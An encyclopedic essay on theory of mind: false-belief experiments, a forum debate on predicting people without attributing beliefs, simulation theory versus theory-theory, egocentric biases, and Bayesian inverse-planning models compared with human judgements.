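# Theory of mind in predicting and influencing other agents, and its limits

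## What theory of mind is, and what predicting without one would mean

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, to others and to use these attributions to predict, explain or change their behaviour. A person uses it when she sees a colleague pat his pockets, turn round and head back to the office, and concludes that he thinks he left his keys there. Psychologists study the capacity in children and non-human animals, philosophers debate what it consists of, and computer scientists have tried to build it into machines and to find out whether machines already have it.

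The term "theory of mind" comes from the psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a man struggling with a problem, such as bananas hanging out of reach, and let her choose between photographs, one of which showed a solution. She usually chose the solution. They proposed that she credited the man with a purpose and with knowledge of how to achieve it. They used the word "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferring them makes it possible to make predictions.

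In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) point out that the "a" in "a theory of mind" suggests there can be different ones, so a chimpanzee, a child and an adult might each have their own. They also distinguish the theory from the models people build with it. A model covers one agent in one situation, such as a student choosing among food trucks, while the theory is the general knowledge that lets a person build such a model for a new situation.

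Premack and Woodruff seriously considered a rival explanation, that Sarah knew the sequences of events on the tapes and simply picked the photograph that completed each one. They thought that expectations do come from such associations in highly familiar situations, and that a theory has to generate them only in novel ones. Much of the later argument about who has a theory of mind depends on this distinction.

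### The false-belief test

A correct prediction does not show that the predictor thought about anyone's mind. An observer who knows there is chocolate in a basket can predict from that fact alone that a hungry man searching the room will look there. A better test uses a person who is mistaken, because his belief and the facts then lead to different predictions, and an observer who considers only the facts will get it wrong. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) credits this idea to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators on the chimpanzee paper. Another of those commentators, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, similarly suggested letting the chimpanzee see someone turn a key while the man she is watching looks elsewhere (*Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, 1978).

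Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner made this into an experiment with children in 1983. Each child watched a character put an object in one place and leave, then saw the object moved to another. The child was asked where the character would look for it on his return. According to the abstract in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both stories they heard, while 57% of four- to six-year-olds and 86% of six- to nine-year-olds did.

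The best-known version uses two dolls and comes from *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985). Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne moves it to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, to check that the child noticed the move and remembers the original location. Every child answered both of these control questions correctly. On the question about Sally, 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome passed both trials, while 16 of 20 autistic children failed both by pointing to where the marble really was.

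Failing the false-belief test is weaker evidence than it seems that a child lacks a theory of mind. Bloom and German note that the test also requires a child to follow a story, remember two locations and hold back the obvious answer, and that three-year-olds fail a similar task about an out-of-date photograph, which involves no false beliefs. Children too young to pass the test still do a good deal of mindreading. In an experiment by O'Neill, two-year-olds who wanted a toy from a high shelf were more likely to name it and gesture towards it if their parent had been out of the room when it was put there.

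Bloom and German thought passing the false-belief task was much more informative than failing it, but passing doesn't prove that the subject attributes beliefs. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, observe that a subject can give the right answer about Sally by using the heuristic "people look for things where they last saw them", without attributing any belief to her. Researchers still dispute whether apes, infants and language models succeed by using such rules.

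### Predicting, explaining and influencing

Answering the question about Sally requires only a prediction. Explaining why she went to the basket and getting her to go to the box instead are different tasks, though writers often don't distinguish the three. In *Planning with Theory of Mind*, Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022) complain that nearly every classic paper treats prediction as the whole purpose of theory of mind.

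Predicting an agent and influencing it are different tasks, because a good predictor of an event need not be a cause of it. If an alarm clock rings each morning just before the newspaper arrives, its ringing is a good predictor of the delivery, but setting it an hour earlier will not bring the paper sooner. To choose an effective action, a planner needs to know what depends on what. Influence can also occur without prediction. Ho and colleagues imagine a woman, Grace, whose friend Harold smiles whenever she uses a certain turn of phrase. She may come to use it more often purely out of habit, without a model of Harold or any expectation about what he will do next.

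*A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) contrasts theory of mind with pattern recognition that forecasts trajectories, which can be accurate without giving a reason for its forecasts. For Cuzzolin, the ability to explain why people act as they do is arguably the main reason to want a machine to have a theory of mind.

Moore and colleagues distinguish three kinds of theory of mind. Associative theory of mind links signs of mental states to behaviour, for example a frown to a refusal. Causal theory of mind represents mental states as causes of behaviour that can themselves be changed. Planning theory of mind uses causal theory of mind during an interaction to choose actions that will change what another person believes, wants or does.

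### Steve and the red light

Users of the forum LessWrong discussed what it would mean to predict people without a theory of mind in the comments on Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One commenter claimed that a machine could manipulate people without a theory of mind. Another could not see what this meant, since anything that can predict people seems to have a theory of mind in some sense.

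The reply was a story about a man named Steve, who gives more to charity on days when he has seen a blinking red light before 9 AM. One observer knows that Steve believes the light is a message from God that he has not been charitable enough. The other knows only that Steve has given 20% more on days when he saw such a light. Both expect a larger donation after the next light, and either could try to cause one by showing him a blinking red lamp.

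The observer who knows the correlation has a behaviour rule, a learned link from an observable cue to a likely action with no mental state in between. The observer who knows what the light means to Steve has a mental-state model, which represents what another agent believes and wants and derives the agent's actions from these. Steve believes that God is reproaching him, he wants to do as God asks, and so he gives. (Dennett's name for predicting things this way, on the assumption that they act rationally on their beliefs and desires, is the intentional stance.)

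A third kind of predictor, absent from the story but very important now, is the black-box predictor, a statistical model fitted to people's behaviour with no built-in assumption that they have beliefs or goals. Given ten years of data on Steve's days, including the lights, the weather, his bank balance and the dates of his church's appeals, it would probably find the effect of the light and the nine o'clock cut-off, along with finer patterns that neither observer had noticed. On an ordinary morning it may well give the best forecast of the three.

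The forecasts diverge once the mornings stop being ordinary.

| What happens | Behaviour rule | Black-box predictor | Mental-state model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light blinks at 8 AM, as before | More giving | More giving, with a good estimate of the amount | More giving |
| A friend asks Steve why he gave | No prediction | A prediction only if the data include such answers | He will mention a message from God |
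| Steve loses his faith | More giving after the light | More giving, unless the data cover similar changes | The light stops mattering |
| Steve decides that a dead bird on the doorstep carries the same message | No prediction about birds | No effect of birds, unless the data contain a parallel | More giving after a dead bird |
| Steve catches a neighbour working the lamp | More giving | More giving, unless the data contain a parallel | No extra giving |

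The mental-state model handles the unusual cases with little extra learning because many of its predictions depend on the same parts. Removing the belief in God changes the forecasts about the light, the bird and Steve's own account of himself all together, whereas the behaviour rule needs a separate lesson for each. Ho and colleagues make the same point about Harold, who is looking for a Lebanese food truck. Past experience might let Grace predict how he will react to an empty parking lot, but it won't let her predict how he will react to finding a gorilla or his grandmother there.

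All of this assumes that the observer's model attributes the right belief to Steve. Suppose the red light belongs to a charity's collection van, and Steve has never connected it with God. The mental-state model still correctly predicts what he does on an ordinary morning, though for the wrong reason, but it wrongly predicts how he will explain himself and what he will do if he loses his faith. The crude rule correctly predicts what he will do after losing his faith, because the van keeps coming. A mental-state model allows predictions beyond the available evidence, which is useful if it attributes the right mental states but otherwise leads to errors. Cuzzolin raises a related puzzle and leaves it open: theory of mind is supposed to help with rare situations, for which observations are lacking, but it must itself come from observation unless it is innate or someone supplies it in advance.

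### If the predictions are all the same

Each "unless" in the table describes a way the black-box predictor could match the predictions of a system with a theory of mind. With enough data about enough people, it might even predict that Steve will talk about a message from God when asked, without containing anything that corresponds to his belief. The doubter on LessWrong raised this case. If two systems make all the same predictions, including what Steve would say about his own beliefs, what are people disagreeing about when they say that only one of them has a theory of mind?

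The first answer was that the two sides disagree about the form of a system's internal models. When this was challenged, both sides accepted that it is unhelpful to deny a theory of mind to a system that can predict what people will report about their beliefs and intentions, so the systems that lack one are those that can't. On that view, having a theory of mind depends on the range of predictions a system can make. One reply maintained that, in practice, a system could do a lot with correlations long before it could make such predictions.

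Some scholars define theory of mind by its internal form. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, distinguish matching people's behaviour on a test from matching the computations behind it, and argue that evaluation should aim at the computations. They imagine a program that "multiplies" by looking up answers in a table and adds a new entry whenever it fails. Its score keeps rising, but it never learns to multiply. They also imagine an engineer who hears of the mirror test, in which an animal shows self-recognition by touching a mark on its own forehead after seeing it in a mirror. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot is in view. The robot passes the test, but this does not show that it recognises itself.

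These cases are persuasive partly because we can easily think of situations where each system would fail. The table cannot give a product it has not stored, and the robot's arm would still go to its forehead if the dot were painted on its knee. When we judge that something is missing inside these systems, we also expect them to fail in cases we have not yet seen. The examples therefore give less support than they seem to for the claim that internals matter even when behaviour agrees in every case.

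No physical system could store a table that agreed everywhere, because for Steve it would need an entry for every situation he might meet and every wording of every question someone might put to him. A predictor that covers an open-ended range of cases has to work out its answers from a smaller stock of parts. Bennett made a similar argument in 1978. He asked why Sarah should not have reached her predictions by purely behavioural computation, and thought the best answer was that this would need an extremely complex inference, while reasoning through the man's beliefs was fairly simple. He was unsure whether that was true of the first experiments. The argument also shows only what is likely, and it weakens as the predictor's capacity grows, since a large statistical model can handle complexity that a chimpanzee presumably cannot.

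*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a related result about agents facing distribution shifts, which are differences between the situations a predictor learned from and those in which it is used. Any agent that keeps its regret, meaning its shortfall from the best possible decisions, within a bound across a large set of these shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. For optimal agents, the model is exact. The theorem concerns decision-makers and environments in general. Applied to Steve, it suggests that if his beliefs are among the causes of his giving, an agent that kept choosing well around him through enough changes would need something inside it that plays the same causal role as those beliefs, though it need not resemble folk psychology.

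Breadth of success is the main evidence here, because it is easy to describe a system in terms of beliefs. *General agents contain world models* (2025) points out that methods for fitting beliefs and preferences to an agent's choices may assign both even to an agent that picks among its available actions *A* purely at random, with probability π(*a* | *s*) = 1/|*A*| in every state *s*. Such an agent needs no model of the world. Similarly, being able to describe a predictor as attributing a belief to Steve does not show that it does so.

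Defining theory of mind by a predictor's structure and defining it by the range of situations the predictor can handle are therefore closer than they first appear. It makes sense to treat the difference as one of structure that shows up in new situations. A predictor has a theory of mind to the extent that something in it represents what the other agent believes and wants, and that representation shapes its predictions. Without examining the predictor's internals, the evidence for this is how well it copes with distribution shift, when situations differ from those it learned from. If two systems never diverged in any possible situation, there would still be a fact about how each one worked, but people who only interacted with them could not discover it and would not have much reason to care.

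In practice, it is hard to know which situations are new to a predictor. Hu and colleagues warn that developers may keep updating a commercial language model on test items it has failed, which raises its score without changing how it answers. A dead bird on the doorstep is a fair test of a predictor that has only seen Steve and his lights, but it may be familiar to one trained on much of what people have written about omens.

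## Three accounts of how one mind models another

Omar leaves the office to catch his usual train home. A minute later, his colleague Ruth reads on the rail company's website that the train is cancelled and that a free replacement coach will leave from the car park behind the station. The station's departure board shows the cancellation but not the coach. A city bus to Omar's town stops outside the main entrance, and the next train leaves in an hour. What will Omar do?

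Most people would say that he'll take the bus. There are three main accounts of how Ruth could reach that answer, and on an ordinary evening she would reach it under any of them. The accounts differ in what she must already know and in the mistakes she is likely to make, which is why much of the evidence comes from people's mistakes.

### Predicting Omar in three ways

According to theory-theory, which the psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman have defended, Ruth applies a body of causal generalisations about the mind. For example, people usually believe a sign they have read, don't know about things they have neither seen nor heard of, and tend to do what they believe will get them what they want, unless they see a better option. Ruth also knows that Omar wants to be home for dinner, will look at the board and knows about the bus. She infers that he'll learn of the cancellation but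 not of the coach, and that he'll take the bus. Theory-theorists think that most knowledge of these generalisations is implicit, so she may be unable to state any of them. Gopnik and Wellman also hold that children acquire this knowledge roughly as scientists do, by revising a theory that makes bad predictions, and that people apply the same theory to themselves as to others.

Ruth doesn't have to resemble Omar for this to work, but she needs a generalisation for everything that affects what he does. Suppose Omar waits an hour for the next train because he has already paid for his ticket and can't bear to waste it. If Ruth's theory contains nothing about how people treat money they have already spent, she will predict his behaviour wrongly.

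Simulation theory, which the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed in 1986 and Alvin Goldman took up soon afterwards, removes the need for most of this knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, we represent other people's mental states by "generating similar states and processes in ourselves". The encyclopedia article *Simulation Theory* describes the steps. Ruth pretends to have Omar's goals and beliefs, feeds them into her own decision-making system, lets it reach a pretend decision, and predicts that Omar will make the same one. Simulation theorists say that the system runs "off-line", because it produces a prediction instead of making Ruth get up and walk to the bus stop. She needs no beliefs about how people make decisions. Similarly, someone whose lock is identical to her neighbour's can find out whether a key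 will open his door by trying it in her own, without knowing how locks work.

To simulate Omar, Ruth needs a mind that works like his and the right inputs. Her typical mistake will be to leave something of her own in the simulation. She may predict that he'll walk round to the car park, because she knows about the coach, or that he'll take a taxi, because buses make her sick. But if Ruth, like Omar, hates wasting a ticket, she may correctly predict that he'll wait for the next train, even if she has never noticed this tendency in anybody.

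Dennett's intentional stance is a method of prediction. Ruth asks what Omar ought to believe, given where he is and what he can see, and what he ought to want, given his needs. She then predicts that he will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires ought to do. This differs from theory-theory because Ruth is asking what would make sense for Omar, not how minds usually behave. A chess player can use the same method to predict that a program will take an undefended queen, without knowing anything about its code.

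To use the stance, Ruth has to know Omar's situation and what it would be rational to do in it. Her predictions should be wrong when he is irrational. The money he spent on the ticket is gone whatever he does, so it gives him no reason to wait for an hour. Using the stance, Ruth would therefore predict that he'll take the bus.

### The order in which children pass belief tasks

If children build up a theory of mind piece by piece, they should master its parts in a regular order. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes five tasks that test this. The tasks check whether children understand that people can want different things, hold different beliefs about the same situation, be ignorant of something, believe something false, and feel one emotion while showing another. Hundreds of preschoolers in North America and Europe found each task harder than the one before. *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind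 Understandings in Chinese Children* compares 140 children in Beijing with 135 English-speaking children in the United States and Australia, and reports a common sequence with some sociocultural differences.

Theory-theorists expected this order, but a simulation theorist can explain much of it too. In the task about different beliefs, nobody tells the child which belief is true, so she has no known fact to set aside. In the false-belief task, she has to reason as if something she knows to be true were false, which is a bigger adjustment to make before using her own mind as the model.

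Researchers also disagree about whether children acquire a new concept when they begin to pass false-belief tasks at about four. According to Westra's *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task* (2016), empiricists think they do, while nativists think younger children already have the concept but fail because of the task's other demands. Some results support the nativists. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* cites an experiment by Siegal and Beattie in which young children did better when asked where the character would look *first* for the object. It is hard to see why one extra word would help a child who has no concept of belief. The same article reports that younger children were as likely as older ones to pass a false-belief task in which they did not have to overcome their own knowledge of the answer. Moreover, the evidence for a change at four comes mainly from urban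 societies with formal schooling, according to *Developmental Unity of False Belief Understanding Across Cultures*.

A better test of theory-theory targets its claim that people use the same theory to understand themselves and others. In the unexpected contents task, a child opens a crayon box and finds birthday candles inside. The experimenter asks her what a friend who has never seen the box will think is in it, and what she thought was in it before she opened it. If this claim is right, she should get both questions wrong until she has the concept of false belief, and both right after that. If people instead understand others by starting from awareness of their own minds, as some simulation theorists hold, the question about herself should be easier.

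In 2001 Wellman and two colleagues combined the results of more than 50 studies and found no significant difference between the questions, which they counted against simulation theory. Sobel (2023), in *Growing out of your own mind*, repeated the analysis with 91 papers and datasets containing 9,201 data points, and found that younger three-year-olds did better on the question about themselves, while older four-year-olds did better on the question about the friend. Sobel found the same pattern among 1,231 children tested in a single laboratory. The effect is small. When Sobel drew random samples from those children, even samples with 200 in each age group showed it less than half the time, and the earlier studies that asked both questions averaged about 35 children.

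Neither side had predicted a crossover. Sobel suggests that once children understand that opening the box changed their minds, the question about oneself becomes a memory question, and that what they now know distorts the memory. The early advantage gives some support to the idea that self-understanding comes first, and theory-theorists lose a result they had used against their rivals. The advantage matters less to Gordon, who denies that a simulator has to recognise her own mental states before attributing them to someone else.

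### How the predictor's knowledge leaks

Gordon argues in *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World* that people begin by projecting their own view of the world onto others and then correct it where necessary. His example is a pedestrian with a puddle in his path. We expect him to step around it, and we explain his doing so by the puddle. We do not usually mention his belief that there is a puddle, and doing so would suggest that something was wrong, such as a trick of the light. Gordon thinks the brain uses one unlabelled record of the facts to plan our own actions and to interpret other people's. He compares this with video compression, in which each frame is used to predict the next and only the differences are stored.

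A theory-theorist could reply that we know people tend to avoid puddles. Gordon doubts that he learned this by watching people near puddles, and thinks it more likely that he projected his own wish to stay dry. He asks whether a runner in a hundred-metre race would go round a puddle on the track or straight through it. He has no rule for this, so he imagines being the runner and bases his answer on details such as whether it is a practice run.

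On this account, Ruth's knowledge of the coach will affect her prediction unless she excludes it, which Gordon calls "decoupling". Omar was not looking at the website, so Ruth disconnects the fact about the coach from her planning on his behalf. If she doesn't, she will expect him to go to the car park.

Psychologists call this kind of error the curse of knowledge. Susan Birch and Paul Bloom tested adults for it in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007). In their story, a girl named Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin to another container and then rearranges all of them, so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants estimated the probability that Vicki would look first in each container. Those who did not know where the violin was gave the red container 23% on average, while those who knew it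 was in the red container gave 34%, although Vicki knew the same things in both versions. When participants knew that the violin was in a purple container in a different spot, the knowledge made no significant difference. Birch and Bloom concluded that people's knowledge affects their predictions when they can find a plausible reason for the other person to act consistently with it, such as that Vicki might return to the spot where she left the violin.

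The effect is smaller than it first appeared. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven versions of the experiment with about 3,000 people in all. They estimated the effect of knowledge at 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original. In their largest experiment, people who knew the violin was in the red container gave that container an average probability of 22%, compared with 17% among people who did not know where the violin was. A difference of that size would rarely change which container people thought most likely.

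*A curse of knowledge or a curse of uncertainty?* (Samuel, 2023) also raises some doubt about whether knowledge is the cause. In two experiments using a similar story about a man looking for a ball, Samuel told some participants which box the ball was now in and told others only that it had moved. The second group gave a higher probability that the man would look in the boxes the story had never mentioned, although he had no more reason to look there. Samuel suggests that egocentric errors may be more likely when people deliberate, for example because they are uncertain.

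Research with children shows more clearly which parts of a person's own mental state affect their judgments of other minds. Birch (2005) describes an experiment in which preschoolers saw pairs of new toys, each with something special inside, and learned that a puppet named Percy had played with one toy of each pair before. The children misjudged Percy's knowledge when they knew what was inside, but not when they didn't. If they had simply copied their own state of mind onto Percy, their ignorance should have misled them as much as their knowledge did. Gordon's version of simulation theory is consistent with this result because it holds that people project facts, and a child who doesn't know what is in a toy has no fact to project.

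People also seem to start from their own tastes. Gordon cites brain-imaging work by Tamir and Mitchell, who asked participants whether strangers would, for instance, fear public speaking or enjoy winter sports. Part of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in thinking about people, responded more strongly the further participants' answers about a stranger were from their own preferences. This fits the idea that people begin with themselves and then adjust.

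Simulation theorists would expect these leaks, but the leaks don't rule out theory-theory. Someone can apply a good theory to the wrong data, and a vivid fact may get into Ruth's reasoning about Omar whether she reasons by generalisations or by pretence. *Cutting Corners in Theory of Mind* (Roth, Marsella and Barsalou, 2022) offers some evidence of how people reason, from 60 adults who predicted which way an agent searching for a book would turn in a maze. Participants who had seen where the book was tended to predict a turn towards it, but with only 20 people in each group the effect was not statistically significant. The explanations did differ significantly. Participants who had seen the book drew more on their own knowledge, with remarks such as "It was where the book was", while those who had not seen it were more likely to consider the agent's point of view. A leak would produce this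 pattern, though participants may instead have chosen for one reason and given another afterwards.

### The director task

The psychologist Boaz Keysar and his colleagues looked for egocentric errors in conversation. In their director task, a "director" sits on the other side of a set of shelves and tells a participant which objects to move. Some compartments are closed at the back, so only the participant can see into them. Suppose there are three candles and the smallest is in a closed compartment. When the director asks for the small candle, he must mean the medium-sized one, which is the smaller of the two he can see. Rubio-Fernández (2017) recounts that participants over a long series of studies tended to consider the hidden candle first, and some reached for it. Keysar concluded that listeners begin with an egocentric interpretation and correct it afterwards. Other researchers think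 that, from the earliest stages, listeners take account of what both people can see.

It isn't clear that the task requires a theory of mind. A participant could make no errors by following the rule "ignore the closed compartments", and Rubio-Fernández (2016) found that selective attention alone is enough for the best possible performance on the usual measures. Adults did equally well when experimenters replaced the director with a camera. In the same experiments, autistic adults did as well as other participants with either the director or the camera.

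Still, Rubio-Fernández's measures based on how people communicate indicated that participants actively represent what the director knows. Other experimenters found that adults made more errors when they had to follow the speaker's perspective than when they followed an arbitrary rule, which suggests that taking a perspective takes some extra work. Participants may therefore have an accurate model of the director and still look at the wrong candle because they don't use the model in time. The task is better evidence about when people use a theory of mind than about what the theory consists of.

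### Predicting irrational choices

The accounts differ more in their predictions about irrational behaviour. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the right. Someone using the intentional stance has no reason to expect this, and neither does someone whose theory contains no generalisation about position. A simulator ought to do better, since her own decision-making presumably has the same quirk. But critics of simulation theory point out that the results of such experiments usually surprise people who hear about them.

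Simulation theorists answer that imagining a table of stockings is different from standing in front of one, so the simulator's decision system gets the wrong input. They may well be right, but they can explain any failed prediction this way unless they can say beforehand which inputs imagination can supply.

Dennett replies that when an agent malfunctions, he recommends switching to the design stance and predicting its behaviour from how it was built and how such systems tend to fail. Ruth could do this for Omar if she knew that people hate to waste what they have paid for. But then she would be using a generalisation about how minds work, as theory-theorists say she does all along.

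### Whether the accounts are rivals

Simulation theorists face a similar difficulty over inputs. Before Ruth can simulate Omar, she has to decide what to pretend, and that seems to require knowledge about minds. For instance, she must realise that a person who hasn't seen the website won't know about the coach. Gordon answers that Ruth doesn't have to choose most inputs, because they are the facts she already uses for herself, and that many corrections only require her to imagine being somewhere else. This means she needs less theory, but she still needs some generalisations about minds, such as "people don't know what they haven't seen or heard".

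*Simulation Theory* recounts how Dennett pressed the point further. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, his answer will depend on how much he knows about bridges. He asked why pretending to be another person should be any different. Goldman replied by distinguishing two kinds of simulation. A theory has to drive the simulation of a bridge, because nothing in a person works like one. But Ruth can simulate Omar by letting her own decision-making system run, because it is much like his. This reply is convincing to the extent that Omar resembles Ruth, and it implies that simulation should get worse as people become less alike.

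Another worry is that the difference between the two accounts disappears once the theory is tacit. The philosophers Martin Davies and Tony Stone examined this "threat of collapse". If having a tacit theory of decision-making requires only a mechanism whose parts interact as the theory describes, then Ruth's own decision-making system qualifies, and she uses a tacit theory whenever she simulates. Theory-theorists and simulation theorists would then be describing the same thing.

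A good reply is that Ruth's system embodies knowledge about buses, timetables and dinner, which she draws on when she thinks about what to do in Omar's place. That doesn't mean she has any knowledge *about* decision-making, just as a calculator that adds correctly doesn't contain a theory of calculators. The two accounts also differ in practice. If a blow to the head altered how Ruth made her own decisions, her predictions about other people would change in the same way if she made them by simulation, but they need not change if she used a separate theory, even a tacit one.

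Heal turned the argument from complexity against theory-theory. No one has a theory that lists the conclusions people will draw from every possible set of premises, so to predict what Omar will conclude from a long and unfamiliar set of facts, Ruth has to think about the subject herself and work out what follows. This seems right for reasoning, but it is less convincing for moods, forgetfulness or the effects of drink, which Ruth can't reproduce by thinking about a subject.

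Theory-theorists have critics within developmental psychology too. Leslie (2000) accepts that people form opinions about when beliefs are likely to be false, but argues that they must have the concept of belief before they can form such opinions. A child therefore can't get the concept by acquiring the theory.

The intentional stance doesn't describe a psychological process, which is the usual complaint about it. Ruth could work out what a rational agent would do by using generalisations, by imagining herself in Omar's place or by consulting a table. But Dennett mainly wanted to explain what makes such predictions possible and what it is for something to have beliefs. He illustrates this with Martians who can predict people from physics alone. Theory-theory and simulation theory are both possible explanations of how people apply the intentional stance.

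Computer models have not yet settled which account is correct. In inverse planning, an observer infers someone's goals by asking which goals would have made their actions sensible, and this inference can be written as a problem in probability. Gordon notes that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, who developed an influential model of this kind, interpreted it as using a causal theory of rational action, but granted that a simulation account would fit their data just as well. The observer could be running either a stored model of planning or her own planning system backwards.

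For these reasons many researchers now favour hybrid accounts. In the usual version, people simulate the reasoning and choices of those who are like them, and rely on generalisations to set up the simulation, correct it, and deal with states they can't reproduce. This fits the evidence better than either account alone, since it explains both the leaks and people's ability to limit them. But a hybrid account predicts very little unless its supporters specify when each process takes over.

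In *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, Butterfill and Apperly describe a simpler system that tracks other people's perceptions and beliefs, within limits, without representing them as such. For example, an observer might keep track of where someone last encountered an object and expect him to go back there. Butterfill and Apperly suggest that infants, chimpanzees, scrub-jays and adults with too much else to think about may rely on something like this. A distracted Ruth could use it to predict that Omar will go to his usual platform, but not to work out how he will interpret an ambiguous announcement.

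### The interactionist critique

The philosophers Shaun Gallagher and Daniel Hutto think this debate starts from the wrong examples. Ruth is predicting the behaviour of a man she can't see or speak to, and a child in a false-belief test is watching a character who can't answer back, but most social life happens face to face. Gallagher argues that in such cases we can often see from someone's face, posture and movements that he is angry or about to pick up a cup, and respond without inferring or simulating anything. He points out that infants imitate faces, follow a person's gaze and take turns long before they pass any test of belief. Later they learn what things are for by watching other people use them.

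Hutto argues that children learn to explain actions by beliefs and desires through stories, told with an adult's help, about characters who act for reasons. They don't need a theory or a special faculty beforehand. He thinks adults use the skill mainly when someone does something unexpected, and that the most reliable way to find out a person's reasons is to ask them.

Part of this is compatible with simulation theory. Gordon also thinks that people usually explain actions by facts about the situation and mention beliefs only when those explanations fail. If someone asks why Omar took the bus, "his train was cancelled" is normally enough. Gordon observes that people also rely heavily on shared roles to predict each other, since a diner can anticipate what a waiter will do without considering that particular waiter's mind.

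Defenders of mindreading have answers to the other objections. We see anger in a face quickly and easily, but the brain may still be making inferences, since seeing depth is also effortless and depends on a great deal of processing. Gallagher replies that such processing is part of perceiving and involves neither a theory nor a simulation, so the dispute is partly about what counts as inference. Hutto argues that children learn from stories how beliefs and desires lead people to act, but a theory-theorist could reasonably call what they learn a theory. Hutto's account would then disagree with Gopnik and Wellman's mainly about where children get it.

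The critics are probably right that people use theory of mind less often than the standard experiments suggest. But people do sometimes need to predict someone who is out of sight and lacks information that they have. Ruth can't see Omar's face, and she can't work out from what commuters usually do whether he knows about the coach. She could follow Hutto's advice and phone Omar to ask what he is going to do. She would then presumably mention the coach, and he would take it instead.

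## Working out beliefs and goals from actions

Ruth worked out what Omar would do from what she knew he wanted and could see. Observers often have to do the reverse and work out what someone wants and believes from what they do. Inverse planning does this by inverting a model of how agents plan. It expresses Dennett's assumption of rationality mathematically, so psychologists can compare the model's predictions with people's judgements.

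### A walker at a fork

The model starts with an agent who usually, but not always, takes the best option. Each action has a value, which is how good it looks to someone with a particular goal and particular beliefs. The probability that the agent takes an action rises exponentially with its value:

P(*action* | *goal*, *belief*) ∝ exp(β × *value*)

The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and the larger it is, the closer she comes to always choosing the best. Researchers call such an agent noisily rational. Bayes' rule then turns the formula round:

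P(*goal*, *belief* | *action*) ∝ P(*action* | *goal*, *belief*) × P(*goal*, *belief*)

The last term is the prior, meaning how likely the observer thought each combination of goal and belief was before seeing the action.

Suppose a walker at a fork wants to reach either A or B, and the observer thinks these equally likely. The left path takes 2 steps to A and 5 to B, and the right path takes 4 to A and 3 to B. The value of each path is minus the number of steps. With β = 1, a walker who wants A goes left with probability e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴), or about 0.88, while one who wants B goes left with probability e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻³), or about 0.12. If she goes left, the probability that she wants A is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88. With β = 0.5 it is only 0.73, because a less reliable walker is more likely to have gone left by mistake.

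Now suppose she wrongly believes that A and B have swapped places, and the observer knows this. She thinks going left would take her to A in 5 steps or B in 2, and going right would take her to A in 3 or B in 4. With β = 1, she would go left with probability 0.12 if she wanted A and 0.88 if she wanted B. The same left turn now makes it 88% likely that she wants B.

Usually the observer isn't sure what she believes. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that she has mixed up the two places, whichever one she wants, then her left turn makes it about 80% likely that she wants A. If a friend of hers then tells him that she wants B, the probability that she has mixed them up rises from 10% to about 45%. What he learns about her desires changes what he should think about her beliefs, so he has to infer both together.

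### How closely the models match people

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared this kind of calculation with human judgement. They showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through simple mazes and told them it was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked goals. Each animation paused part-way, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes the dot went round a wall with a gap in it. Even when its latest steps suited goals A and B equally well, participants rated A nearly twice as likely, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap.

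In a second experiment, participants saw the alien's path and judged what its goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, they watched up to four complete journeys and predicted which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting place. Baker and colleagues tried versions of inverse planning in which the alien kept one goal throughout, could change its goal, or could have a subgoal. They also tried a simple motion heuristic, that the goal is probably whatever the alien has just moved towards.

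These models assumed that the agent could see the whole maze, so they could not attribute a false belief to it. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) dropped this assumption. In one of its scenarios, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck nearby. He walks past it and round a building until he can see the other parking space, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he liked Mexican food best and had probably expected to find the Mexican truck, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene. In a second experiment, participants knew which food carts an agent preferred and had to work out from the agent's route where each cart stood, without seeing the carts themselves.

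The table gives the correlation between average human judgements and the best inverse-planning model in each experiment, with the motion heuristic for comparison.

| What participants judged | Inverse planning | Motion heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| An alien's current goal | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| An alien's goal at an earlier moment | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| An alien's route from a new starting place | 0.96 | 0.54 |
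| What the student wanted | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| What the student had believed | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Where the unseen food carts were | 0.91 | 0.61 |

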